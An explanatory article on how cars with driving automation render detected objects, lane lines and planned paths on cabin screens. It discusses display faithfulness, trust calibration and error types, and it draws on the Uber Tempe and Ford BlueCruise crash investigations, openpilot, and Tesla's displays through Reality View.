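# In-car displays of what driving automation detects and plans

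## What are these displays, and what are they for?

Many cars that can steer and control their own speed also show a live picture of the surrounding road on a cabin screen. Software generates this picture, called the scene rendering, using data from the car's cameras and other sensors. It shows lane lines, nearby vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, and often the car's planned path. This lets the person in the driver's seat see some of the information the car uses to steer and brake.

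Suppose a driver on a city street has switched on partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise at all times. The driver can clearly see a cyclist riding close to the right-hand lane line, but the screen shows only the lane, a parked van and the car in front. The software may not have detected the cyclist, in which case the car will pass far too close, or it may have detected the cyclist without showing them on the screen. The driver can't tell which from the display and has a few seconds at most to decide whether to step in.

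These displays can show more than road users. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, lists the roadway and curbs as well as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and the Cybertruck's display adds a blue line for the driving path. Some designs also show what other people are likely to do next. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed videos of real drives to 50 people, who watched as passengers of a simulated self-driving car. Each pedestrian had a sign above their head, yellow if they were about to cross and light blue if they were likely to stay on the curb.

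The displays also show system status, usually with an icon or a color. Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, has one instrument-panel icon for driving with hands on the wheel and another for driving hands-free, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Such icons are meant to prevent mode confusion, a driver's mistaken belief about which functions are active and whether the driver or the car is steering or braking.

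The display's location also varies. Tesla puts it on the touchscreen in the center of the dashboard in the Model 3, and in the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel in the Model S. Researchers often use a simulated windshield instead, with graphics directly over the objects they refer to. Viewers then don't have to match a small drawing to the street outside, so results from windshield overlays may not apply to dashboard screens.

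### The same picture for a supervisor and a passenger

How much the missing cyclist matters depends on the role of the person in the driver's seat. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the important boundary for displays is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person must supervise the features constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed (SAE International, 2021). At Level 3, the person must drive when the feature requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, the feature will not require anyone to take over.

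The full standard, J3016, defines supervising as monitoring the feature's performance, responding when it does something inappropriate, and completing whatever else the driving task requires (SAE International, 2021). A passenger has no role in operating the vehicle. A person's role can change during a trip. For example, someone in the driver's seat of a car with a Level 4 highway feature is a passenger while the feature is active and a driver before and after.

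For a passenger, the display explains what the car is doing and reassures. If it omits a cyclist whom the car then avoids, the passenger may be left uneasy, or perhaps reluctant to use the service again. A driver supervising the automation can already see the cyclist through the windshield, more clearly than any drawing could show, but needs to know whether the software has detected the cyclist too. The screen is one of the few places to check this before the car acts, although the driver has to look away from the cyclist to do so.

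Human-factors researchers discuss this need as situation awareness, which means noticing what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what happens next. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) models it as a basis for decisions in changing conditions. On the city street, a driver with situation awareness sees the cyclist, understands that the lane is too narrow to share, and expects a close pass unless the car slows. A supervising driver needs the same awareness of the automation, which means knowing what it has detected, what it is doing and what it will do. Endsley identified attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness, so a display that improves awareness of the automation can reduce awareness of the road.

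An experiment by Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), reported in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, shows how much the meaning of a result depends on the driver's role. Thirty people drove a simulator that kept its lane and speed but could not steer around stopped vehicles, so they had to take over to avoid them. Between takeovers they searched for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen, earning a point for each one found and losing 15 or 25 points for reacting too late. They heard no warning, a spoken status update, or an update with a suggested action. With more information, drivers trusted the automation more and scored better on the letter search. That is a good result for drivers who are allowed to look away from the road, but a display that had the same effect on a driver who must supervise constantly would be distracting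 them from supervising.

### Trust, calibration and faithfulness

A definition of trust has to allow for too much of it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later work on cars builds on, defines trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. The review distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behavior. A driver can trust a system and still not use it, or distrust it and leave it on out of fatigue.

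Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A driver may trust a car's lane keeping but not its handling of cyclists, or trust it at noon but not in heavy rain at dusk. Good calibration in traffic depends on such distinctions because a system's reliability changes from one street to the next. An average trust score is therefore weak evidence of whether a display works, especially since a display that raises trust helps people who had underrated the system but harms those who had overrated it.

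A display can support calibration only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it matches the information the driving software acts on. A faithful display can still be inaccurate. If the software has failed to detect the cyclist, a screen without a cyclist is wrong about the street but faithful, and the driver is right to take the missing cyclist as a warning. The same screen is unfaithful if the software has detected the cyclist and is already planning to slow down, and a driver who takes it as a warning is misled about the car. Carmakers do not promise full faithfulness. Tesla, for example, tells owners that the picture may leave out things the system takes into account.

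### Four ways the picture can be wrong

A cyclist who is on the road but not on the display is a missed object. If the cyclist is missing because the perception software did not report them, the error is a missed detection. A missed object is the most serious display error for a driver supervising the automation, and the hardest to notice, because nothing appears on the screen to attract the eye. The driver can find it only by comparing the screen with the road.

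A ghost detection is an object that the software reports but that isn't there. Anyone who looks from the screen to the empty lane can catch it. Some evidence suggests that ghosts reduce trust in the system. Jansen and colleagues cite work by Woide and others in which a bird's-eye view of detected vehicles built trust only when people could check it against the road, and showing nonexistent vehicles reduced trust.

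A misclassified object is a real object that the screen shows as the wrong type. The enthusiast site Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* reports that older Tesla software sometimes drew mailboxes as traffic cones, a fairly harmless error. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a cyclist drawn as a pedestrian, which may matter more because software can predict different movements for cyclists and pedestrians.

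Flicker occurs when an object on the screen appears, vanishes, jumps or changes type while the real object does not. The best-known case of changing type comes from a test vehicle rather than a consumer display. In March 2018, an Uber test car under the control of a developmental automated system, with an operator in the driver's seat, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines the crash. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the software kept changing its classification of her, among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and so could not correctly predict her path. A flickering icon would have been a symptom of this failure, though on a screen it might have looked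 like a cosmetic fault.

An icon may jump because of how the display draws it, even when the driving software has a steady estimate of the object's position. A flicker is therefore not always a sign of danger, but the driver sees the same jump whether the display or the estimate caused it.

### Detecting, displaying and responding

If the cyclist does appear on the screen and the display is faithful, the driver knows that the software has detected something there, but not whether the car will brake or move over. SAE International's definition of "object and event detection and response" has two parts. The first is detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and preparing to respond, and the second is carrying out an appropriate response. A system can do the first and fail at the second. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and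 tracked her until it hit her.

Some cars are designed not to respond to certain things they detect. The NTSB reports that above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have detected but have never registered as moving. Ford explained that at long range the software can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stationary vehicle, and that braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual carries general warnings about the cruise control but does not mention this restriction. Even if a display accurately showed such a vehicle, a driver going 70 mph would be wrong to conclude that the cruise control would slow down for it.

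An icon of a car looks the same whether the software's confidence in the detection is high or low, unless the designers draw the difference. Ford's software rates its confidence in each detection from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking requires a 5. In March 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai at about 72 mph on a Philadelphia highway, killing two people. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. In the recorded data, the stopped car first appears 0.4 seconds before impact, about 49 feet away, with a confidence of 0. These data come from the driving software and don't record what the driver's panel showed.

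Cars also respond to things they do not display. The website Not a Tesla App notes that Tesla's test software reacted to speed bumps for several versions before the screen showed them.

### Two opposing hypotheses

A driver who watches such a display for months may learn from its errors. When a cyclist never appears on the screen, the driver discovers a weakness in the software without a crash or even a hard stop. Lee and See offer some support for this idea when they advise designers to show the automation's intermediate results in a form that operators can understand, and to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". The studies they review suggest that people can learn fairly precisely which automation to distrust. Faults in one automatic controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. People also kept relying on faulty automation when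 they knew about the fault in advance, and a small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one.

The last finding suggests that a driver could learn to allow for a screen that always misses cyclists at dusk, whereas random flicker may only make the driver vaguely distrustful, possibly of a system that is driving well. To learn from the display's errors, the driver has to look at the screen, compare it with the road, and judge correctly whether the fault is in the perception software or only in the drawing.

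The opposing hypothesis is that people trust the system because of how the display looks. Drivers who see a dozen correctly placed cars in a smooth, detailed rendering may conclude that the system is competent and not notice that a cyclist is missing. Lee and See report that more realistic images increased trust in a target-detection aid and led people to rely on its cues more, and that pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Degraded imagery lowered trust. None of these studies involved cars, and the tasks were very different from watching a road for an hour, but they show that appearance alone can change trust. This effect can also be useful. In one signal-detection task, the experimenters made reliable sources of information brighter than unreliable ones, and participants gave the reliable ones more weight.

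Both effects could occur in the same driver on the same trip, so the dispute is about which is stronger and under what conditions. If drivers learn from the display's errors, those who have seen it miss cyclists should watch the road more closely and take over sooner when cyclists are near. If polished graphics raise trust by themselves, drivers shown better graphics should trust the system more and watch the road less, even when the underlying software has not improved.

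The first hypothesis also depends on drivers acting on the limits they know about, which they do not always do. In February 2024, another Mach-E driver using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Honda had been in the line of sight for about 12 seconds. The NTSB found evidence that the Mach-E driver understood the system's functions and limitations. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road ahead for a total of about one second and mostly looked at the center console for directions to a charging station.

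## How does sensor data become a picture on the screen?

In most cars, two computers produce the picture. The driving computer turns camera images into a list of objects and lane lines, which it uses to plan the car's movements. It also sends the list to the cabin computer, which draws the scene. TMTPost's *四大工程秘密* ("Four engineering secrets", 2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, describes this division as the industry's standard for nearly a decade. If a cyclist on the road is missing from the screen, the cyclist may have been lost at any of several steps between the camera and the display.

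### From camera frames to a drawing

The process starts with camera frames. The independent *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026) reports that openpilot, an open-source partial automation system that drivers add to their own cars, processes 20 frames a second. Some vehicles add other sensors. The NTSB records that the Uber test car in Tempe had eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If a parked van hides a cyclist from every sensor, even a screen that accurately shows what the system detects will leave the cyclist out.

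Next, a neural network searches each frame for objects and gives each candidate a confidence score, often between 0 and 1. The software discards every candidate that scores below a threshold that developers choose. For example, in NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, a guide to the chipmaker's driving software, the command that starts a sample lane detector takes a threshold between 0 and 1.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose that at dusk the detector gives the cyclist a score of 0.45 and a seam of tar in the road a score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the screen shows both the cyclist and a ghost object where the seam is. With a threshold of 0.6, it shows neither, so the cyclist is a missed detection. Because the seam scores higher than the cyclist, removing only the seam requires a better detector, not a different threshold.

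In release notes reprinted by CleanTechnica, Tesla promised that FSD Beta 10.11, an early version of its supervised driving software, would falsely detect far fewer pedestrians and bicycles around tar seams, skid marks and raindrops. Tesla achieved this with more training data and changes to the training process. The update also reduced false slowdowns, so the car had been slowing for some of these false detections, and a screen that displayed them correctly showed what the software had detected.

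Different parts of a car can apply different confidence thresholds to the same detection. Ford's emergency braking, for example, acts only on the highest confidence rating. A display with a lower threshold than the brakes shows objects that don't trigger braking, while one with a higher threshold leaves out objects the car is already responding to.

Tracking software links the cyclist in one frame to the cyclist in the next, which a detector that handles each frame separately cannot do. It then calculates speed and direction from the change in position. When two cyclists ride close together, the software can mix them up, which makes their icons jump. It also has rules for when to add a new object and when to delete one that the detector has stopped reporting, and these rules largely determine how much the picture flickers.

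Classification gives the object a type, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car, often in the same network that detects it. Errors at this step can make the display show the wrong type or flicker between types.

The last two steps before drawing are prediction, which estimates where each object will go, and planning, which sets the car's own path. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) treat detection, prediction and planning as successive stages and point out that a display could show the errors of each. Most scene renderings show mainly detection, so every icon can be correct even when a prediction is wrong. In the FSD Beta 10.11 notes, Tesla also promised fewer unnecessary slowdowns for vehicles that would not cross the car's path. Before that update, a driver could have seen another vehicle drawn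 in the right place and still felt the car brake for no visible reason.

Finally, the cabin computer draws the scene, usually with a 3D engine of the kind used in video games. According to TMTPost, Tesla has used one called Godot, and Unity and Unreal are common elsewhere. The engine reads each object's type and position and places a matching ready-made model there.

This step can introduce new errors. If the data arrive late or unevenly, icons stutter even when the detections are steady. Tesla's engineers evidently found some stuttering of this kind, because in the 10.11 notes Tesla attributes a more stable display to a 15% improvement in data transfer between the computers, not to a change in perception.

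Designers also add rules about when to draw something. Tesla's *Lane Assist*, a page of the Model Y manual, describes colored lines that mark objects close to the side of the car and says they normally appear only between about 7 and 85 mph. The Model S version says that cars built since about January 2023 may not show these lines while moving, although the function still monitors the surroundings. According to Volvo's *Lane Keeping Aid display*, the lane lines in some Volvos' instrument panels turn white when the car detects the road's lane markings, and go dark when it can't detect them, is going too slowly, or is on a road that is too narrow. A driver who sees dark lines on a narrow road therefore can't tell whether the camera can find the markings.

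### How smoothing hides errors

Detectors often miss an object in one frame and find it again in the next. Smoothing keeps the object on the screen during these brief misses. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the drawback of smoothing.

Suppose a detector runs at 20 frames a second and finds the cyclist in 90% of frames, with each miss independent of the others. A display that draws the raw detections drops the cyclist in about 2 frames every second, which looks like a constant twitch. Now add a rule that deletes an object only after five misses in a row. The chance that any given five frames are all misses is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. If *q* is the chance of a miss in each frame, the average wait for *k* misses in a row is

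(1 − *q*^*k*) / ((1 − *q*) × *q*^*k*) frames.

With *q* = 0.1 and *k* = 5, that comes to about 111,110 frames, or 93 minutes, so the cyclist's icon will almost certainly stay on the screen as long as the cyclist is in view.

The table shows what happens under the same rule when the detector gets worse.

| Frames in which the detector finds the cyclist | Misses per second | Average time before the icon disappears |
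|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 93 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 70% | 6 | 29 seconds |
| 50% | 10 | 3.1 seconds |

Suppose the driver has ten seconds to watch the icon while approaching the cyclist. At 80% detection, the detector misses the cyclist twice as often as at 90%, but the chance that the icon disappears at least once is only about 5%. At 50% detection, that chance is about 97%. Smoothing therefore hides mild degradation, and a driver who relies on flicker as a warning is unlikely to see any until the detector has become much worse.

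The rule also keeps the icon on the screen for 0.25 seconds after the cyclist turns off the road. In that time, a car going 30 mph travels 11 feet. Designers can remove most ghosts by requiring, say, three detections in a row before an object appears. If a tar seam looks like a pedestrian in a random 10% of frames, a display without this requirement shows a ghost twice a second, while one with it shows a ghost only about once a minute. The requirement also delays real objects, especially those that are hard to detect. The average wait is 0.19 seconds for an object detected in 90% of frames and 0.7 seconds for one detected in 50%.

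Real misses cluster because their causes, such as glare, a partly hidden bicycle or an unusual posture, last for many frames. If the detector still finds the cyclist in 90% of frames but the misses come in runs of ten, the icon disappears for 0.3 seconds every 5 seconds, instead of once in 93 minutes as it would if misses were independent. A real display with the five-miss rule would therefore flicker more than the table shows. When a smoothed icon disappears, the cause is probably lasting, so the disappearance is more informative than a twitch on a raw display.

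Smoothing makes a display less faithful when only the display uses the smoothed data. The driver then sees a steady cyclist icon while the planning software receives detections that appear and disappear. If the planning software uses the same smoothed tracks, a steady icon correctly shows what the car is acting on. Developers have good reason to smooth the data used for driving, since missed or flickering lane lines can make a car drift out of its lane, as NVIDIA explains in a post on lane detection.

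### Changing labels in the Tempe crash

The NTSB's record of the Tempe crash shows how the software's prediction of the pedestrian's path changed each time the system relabeled her. She was crossing from the car's left, and the system labeled her as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
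| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The labels mattered because the software predicted an object's movement by combining its previous positions with a goal typical of its type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the previous positions, which were the evidence that she was moving sideways toward the car's path. It then predicted that she would either stay still or continue along the next lane, and neither prediction required the car to slow down.

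Two other rules made this worse. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian from one moment to the next, and it never classified her as one.

Uber's automated driving system planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right 1.5 seconds before the crash. By 1.2 seconds before the crash, that was no longer possible, and a feature meant to prevent false alarms then delayed braking for one second. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

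The operator could not have noticed any of this on the car's tablet. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it, according to the NTSB, and the operator was looking down toward a phone for most of the last six seconds. But we can use the record to work out what a rendering of the scene would have shown. A raw rendering would have switched rapidly between a car and an unknown object, then shown a bicycle. If the display had changed an icon only after a new label had lasted half a second, and none of the rapid switches lasted that long, the icon would have changed just twice, to an unknown object 4.7 seconds before impact and to a bicycle 2.1 seconds before. Between those changes, the icon would have stayed the same while the software repeatedly lost the information it needed.

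### Three ways to draw the scene

Displays usually show detected objects by placing stock 3D models in the scene. This produces a clean picture from any angle, including a view from above and behind the car that no camera on the car could record. But the detail comes from the model library, so the screen will show a helmeted rider on a bicycle even if the software has only a box, a position and the label "cyclist". If the library has no model for an object, the display must substitute another or leave the object out.

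A second method draws the software's output over the camera image, so viewers can check whether a cyclist is marked without looking back and forth between the screen and the street. Colley and colleagues did this with a video of a drive through the city of Ulm, which 216 people watched online while imagining themselves as passengers. A neural network assigned each pixel to a type of object, and the overlay colored pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signposts yellow. Anything the network missed stayed uncolored. A second network estimated whether pedestrians intended to cross. The researchers drew arrows for the predicted paths of vehicles by hand, because they knew of no method that could estimate the paths from video alone. Unlike the red and blue patches, the arrows therefore contained no real perception errors.

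openpilot uses overlays in a product. Its device shows the road ahead with the lane lines, road edges, planned path and a marker on the vehicle in front. The *openpilot Documentation* describes a system that controls speed and keeps the car in its lane while a second camera checks that the driver is attentive, so its user is a supervisor. The display code makes a lane line more opaque as the model's probability for it rises, and a road edge fainter as the uncertainty about its position grows. A driver on a worn road can thus see a line fade before it disappears, which a simple threshold would prevent.

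Some features of the overlay are display settings rather than measurements. According to the FrogPilot Wiki, users of a modified version of openpilot can set the thickness of the lane lines, which by default matches the 4-inch average for US road markings, and can hide the marker on the vehicle in front.

The meaning of the path openpilot displays has also changed. At first the display showed the driving model's prediction of where a human would drive, which did not necessarily start at the car's current position. A separate planner then worked out how to get the car onto that path. The company behind openpilot, comma, later switched the display to the planner's 10-second trajectory, because it better represented what the car would attempt, and added a color gradient for planned acceleration. Then *openpilot 0.10*, a 2025 release, introduced a new planner, and the driving model began to predict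 a path starting from the car's current position. The driver saw a band on the road ahead in every version, but how accurately it showed what the car would attempt varied between versions.

In a third method, a neural network trained on driving footage generates the picture as video, producing every pixel using a compressed numerical description of the current camera images. Tesla's Reality View, new in November 2026, works this way. Generating each frame from scratch would make the picture flicker badly, so the network smooths the video by starting from its own previous frame, adding some noise, and then removing the noise, guided by the newest camera data. TMTPost calculates that Tesla's network produces the video in blocks of 222 milliseconds.

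Generated video can show things that have no stock model, such as a puddle or the lights on a tree, but it also makes different errors. TMTPost reports that the lettering on road signs drifted and warped as test cars approached. With stock models, viewers can at least guess that the helmet is generic. In a generated street, they can't tell details the cameras captured from plausible ones the network filled in. There may also be no list of objects behind the picture, in which case nobody can tell whether the display left out a cyclist that the software had reported with, say, 0.6 confidence.

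### When the driving software doesn't use the displayed objects

In the traditional design, the planner works from the list of objects. If the display shows that list faithfully, a missing cyclist is a useful warning that the planner lacks that information too. End-to-end driving networks weaken this connection between the display and the planner because they turn camera images into steering and acceleration without an intermediate list that people can read. Tesla has gradually removed such lists from its driving software since version 12, according to TMTPost. A carmaker that wants to show icons for objects then needs an additional output that reports them to the display.

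comma states the consequence plainly in *openpilot 0.11*, the notes for a 2026 release. The system's vision network still predicts lane lines, road edges and information about the vehicle in front. But these outputs are "only used for visualization", apart from a fallback that uses the vehicle in front. A separate small network, trained in a simulator that is itself a neural network, chooses how to steer and accelerate. If every lane line vanished from the screen, the steering commands would be the same.

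The display and the driving still depend on the same vision network. It produces the lane lines and, as the codebase analysis explains, extracts the image features that the driving network works from. Glare that blinds the camera will therefore probably impair both. In less extreme conditions, they can disagree. On a freshly paved road with no markings, the lines on the screen may be faint or missing while the car steers well by the curb and the traffic. A driver who takes over for that reason has misread the display. It is more dangerous when the lines are crisp and correctly placed but the driving network steers toward one of them.

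The same problem affects generated video. A pothole on the screen is evidence that the cameras and the encoder captured it, but only weak evidence that the car will avoid it. TMTPost argues that because Tesla's picture and its driving decisions come from the same encoded camera data, the driving model has recognized the puddles and potholes on the screen. This doesn't follow, because the shared data may contain enough information to draw a pothole even if the driving network has learned to give that information no weight.

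The connection between what the screen shows and what the car acts on can change when the driver selects a different mode. According to the codebase analysis, in openpilot's standard mode, conventional cruise control software sets the car's speed using radar data and the detected vehicle in front, so the marker on that vehicle shows something the car is acting on. In Experimental mode, the end-to-end network controls the speed, and the detection shown by the marker serves only as a fallback.

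## What does Tesla's screen show, and how closely does it match what the car perceives?

Tesla's software updates have changed how the picture on the screen relates to the driving several times. Some updates showed more of what the software had detected, while others only made the same information look better. In 2024, version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) replaced much of the driving software but left the picture mostly unchanged. Version 15 replaced the drawn icons with generated video, called Reality View, which reached the first owners on November 21, 2026.

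### Lane lines, jittering cars and debris

Autopilot, Tesla's first partial automation system, arrived in October 2015 and drew lane lines and the vehicle ahead in the Model S instrument cluster. This sparse display covered most of what the system needed to stay in its lane and keep its distance. A driver who saw the lane lines vanish had good reason to expect automatic steering to disengage soon.

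In 2018 Tesla began to draw vehicles on all sides of the car, and owners joked about how much they jittered. The cars on the screen shook and turned even at a red light, when all the real cars were standing still. This movement had to be an error, but its cause was not clear from the screen. A truck alongside may fill one camera's view and the edge of another's, which makes its length and angle hard to estimate. The shaking may also have come from a lack of smoothing. The V10 software steadied the drawn cars in 2019 through better detection, more smoothing or both, but owners could not tell which from the screen.

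A few months later Tesla added traffic lights, stop signs and some road markings to the display. The release notes warned that the car would not stop for the lights and signs, and Tesla did not release that feature until spring 2020. Until then, a driver who expected the car to stop for a red light would have run it, even if the screen showed the light correctly.

The first FSD Beta, which a small group of owners received in October 2020, had a cruder display. 新智元's *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, describes colored wireframes on a black background, with boxes for vehicles. Also in 2020, an owner exposed a developer overlay that Tesla had hidden in the car's software. It drew the software's output over the camera images and was more detailed than the customer display. Tesla's engineers could therefore check the images for objects the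 software had missed, which customers couldn't do on their display because it didn't include the camera images.

FSD Beta 9 replaced the wireframes with a tidier scene in July 2021, under the label "mind of car". In a wireframe, a wavering road edge suggests that the software is unsure where the edge is. If the display draws a solid curb there instead, the driver loses that clue, even though the software's estimate is no better.

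The next redesign came with FSD Beta 10.12 in May 2022. According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla may release more detailed vehicle visualizations soon*, the old sedan icon looked like a Model S key fob, and the new one had wheels, windows and a glass roof. The redesign also added open doors and turn signals and changed how the screen showed brake lights. The doors and lights depend on what the cameras detect, but the glass roof is only part of the artwork, and the screen doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of detail.

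Tesla then gave the new models to cars outside the beta program, starting with software version 2022.16. Those cars displayed a more realistic picture but did not gain the beta's ability to drive on city streets.

Version 10.69.2, in September 2022, made a more useful change by drawing unidentified objects as debris. Until then, an object that fitted none of the display's categories could appear as the wrong thing or not at all. Tesla's perception software of that period included an occupancy network, which TMTPost describes as projecting the camera images into a three-dimensional grid and determining which parts of it are occupied. Such a network can detect an object in the lane without identifying it, and the debris icon let drivers see that the object was there. If a person in a bulky costume appeared as debris, the driver would know that the software had detected an obstacle but might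 not expect it to walk, much as Uber's software in Tempe treated unknown objects as stationary.

### The same icons after version 12

According to Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), a copy of the notes for one Tesla update, version 12 of the driving software used a single end-to-end neural network for city streets. Tesla trained the network on millions of video clips, and it replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code.

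The screen still showed cars, people and lane lines, but if it omitted a cyclist on a city street, that was now weaker evidence that the driving software had missed the cyclist too. The older software still drove on highways, so when a driver left the highway, the car switched from a system that planned with detected objects to one that did not need them, while the style of picture on the screen stayed the same.

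According to Tesla's notes for version 15, as reported in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026), Reality View uses less computing power than the old set of separate model signals. This suggests that Tesla had kept some networks or outputs running mainly to supply the display, which may explain how the icons survived.

### What Reality View adds to the screen

Reality View looks like footage from a camera hovering above and behind the car. It shows buildings, trees and street signs as well as traffic, and at night it also shows the glow of headlights and shop fronts. When the car backs out of a parking space, the virtual camera moves around to the front, then swings back behind the car when it goes into drive, according to 新智元. The driver can also move the viewpoint by hand.

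The screen also shows the car's plans. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a blue arrow that floats over the junction where the car plans to turn, or marks its exit at a roundabout. Near the destination, pins mark free parking spaces and the one the car has chosen. A driver can check the displayed street by looking through the windshield, but can check the arrow and the chosen space only by waiting to see where the car goes.

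Owners can fill the screen with Reality View, split it between Reality View and the map, or show only the map. A quiet mode, borrowed from Tesla's robotaxis, shows only the speed and arrival time. This takes little away from a robotaxi passenger, but in a privately owned car the system is still Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so a driver who chooses quiet mode loses the scene rendering and is still responsible for the driving.

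At launch, the feature required Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer and membership in an early access program (deCourville, 2026, *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car*). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a wider release in December.

### How the car generates the street

Most of what is public about the mechanism comes from posts on X by Musk and by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software. First, a network Tesla calls the Universal Vision Encoder compresses the video from all the cameras into numerical features 18 times a second. TMTPost adds that the encoder receives data on the car's motion, and that the features combine information over time, so they can include the likely path of a pedestrian briefly hidden by another vehicle.

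The features then go to two networks. One, with about 3 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), controls the steering, acceleration and braking. The other, with about 1 billion parameters, produces the video. It is a compressed version of a much larger model that Tesla runs in data centers to make synthetic training footage. Musk called the larger model nearly pixel-perfect, but that description may not apply to the small version in the car.

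Elluswamy has instead said that the same end-to-end model drives the car and renders the scene. Taken literally, that means the picture is an output of the network that determines when to brake. Musk's more detailed account puts the split earlier, directly after the encoder. The two statements are compatible if Elluswamy was counting the encoder and both branches as one model. But on Musk's account the video never passes through the 3-billion-parameter network, so it can show only what the shared features contain, not what that network computes from them about a cyclist, for example.

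The video network is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. Conventional diffusion models do this in dozens or hundreds of small steps, too many for live video on a car's computer. Tesla uses a faster variant called mean flow, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT introduced in 2025. The network estimates the average change over the whole route from noise to picture, rather than the direction of change at each small step, so it needs only one step or a few.

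In a simplified form, let *t* be the share of noise in the starting image, from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. Tesla's network starts from the frames it made in the previous round, so the starting image is

*z* = (1 − *t*) × previous picture + *t* × noise.

The network uses *z* and the newest features to estimate the average change, *u*, and then computes

new picture = *z* − *t* × *u*.

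If *t* were 1, nothing of the previous picture would remain, and details such as leaves and bricks would change constantly. If *t* were 0.1, nine-tenths of the starting image would be the old picture, and the street would look steady. But the starting image would still include a cyclist who had just turned off the road, and the network would have to use the new features to remove them. More noise therefore means more flicker but less stale content, much as allowing fewer misses does in a conventional tracker.

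The video network runs on little hardware. The car's computer has six neural-network accelerators, and Musk said that only half of one was left for Reality View. 新智元 estimates this at about 20 trillion operations a second, less than the 35 trillion that Apple quotes for the neural engine in the iPhone 15 Pro. Elluswamy said the total is still lower than the old display needed. The shortage of computing power limits how quickly the network can turn new features into a picture for the driver.

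### How old is the picture?

Musk gave two figures for the timing. The video network produces one block of video for every four updates from the encoder, and each block contains eight frames, which play at 36 frames a second. The two intervals are equal:

4 updates ÷ 18 updates per second = 0.222 seconds

8 frames ÷ 36 frames per second = 0.222 seconds

The network can therefore finish one block just as the previous one stops playing, so the video runs without a gap. The video has two frames for every camera update, so the network has to generate some of the motion itself. This design makes movement on the screen smooth, so the smoothness is only weak evidence that the car's perception is steady.

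We can only estimate the delay between the street and the screen from these figures. Suppose the network reads the features once, at the start of each block, and takes all four updates to compute the block, which then appears on the screen. A child who steps into view just before the network reads the features would appear on the screen 222 milliseconds later. A child who steps out just afterward would be included only in the next block and would appear after 444 milliseconds. The table shows how far the car travels in each case.

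| Speed | Distance in 222 ms | Distance in 444 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 5 feet | 10 feet |
| 30 mph | 10 feet | 20 feet |
| 45 mph | 15 feet | 29 feet |
| 70 mph | 23 feet | 46 feet |

These delays are inferred from the block length, not measured. The cameras, encoder and screen would add to them, but they would be shorter if the network can show the first frames before finishing the rest. The network could also partly compensate by drawing moving objects at their predicted positions, which works for a car at constant speed but not for a child who has just appeared.

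Early testers noticed a slight lag. 新智元 reports that Tesla plans to feed newer features into the video network between its layers, which Musk expects to cut the delay by about 35%. This plan fits the estimate, since it would help most if the features the network now uses are out of date by the time it finishes.

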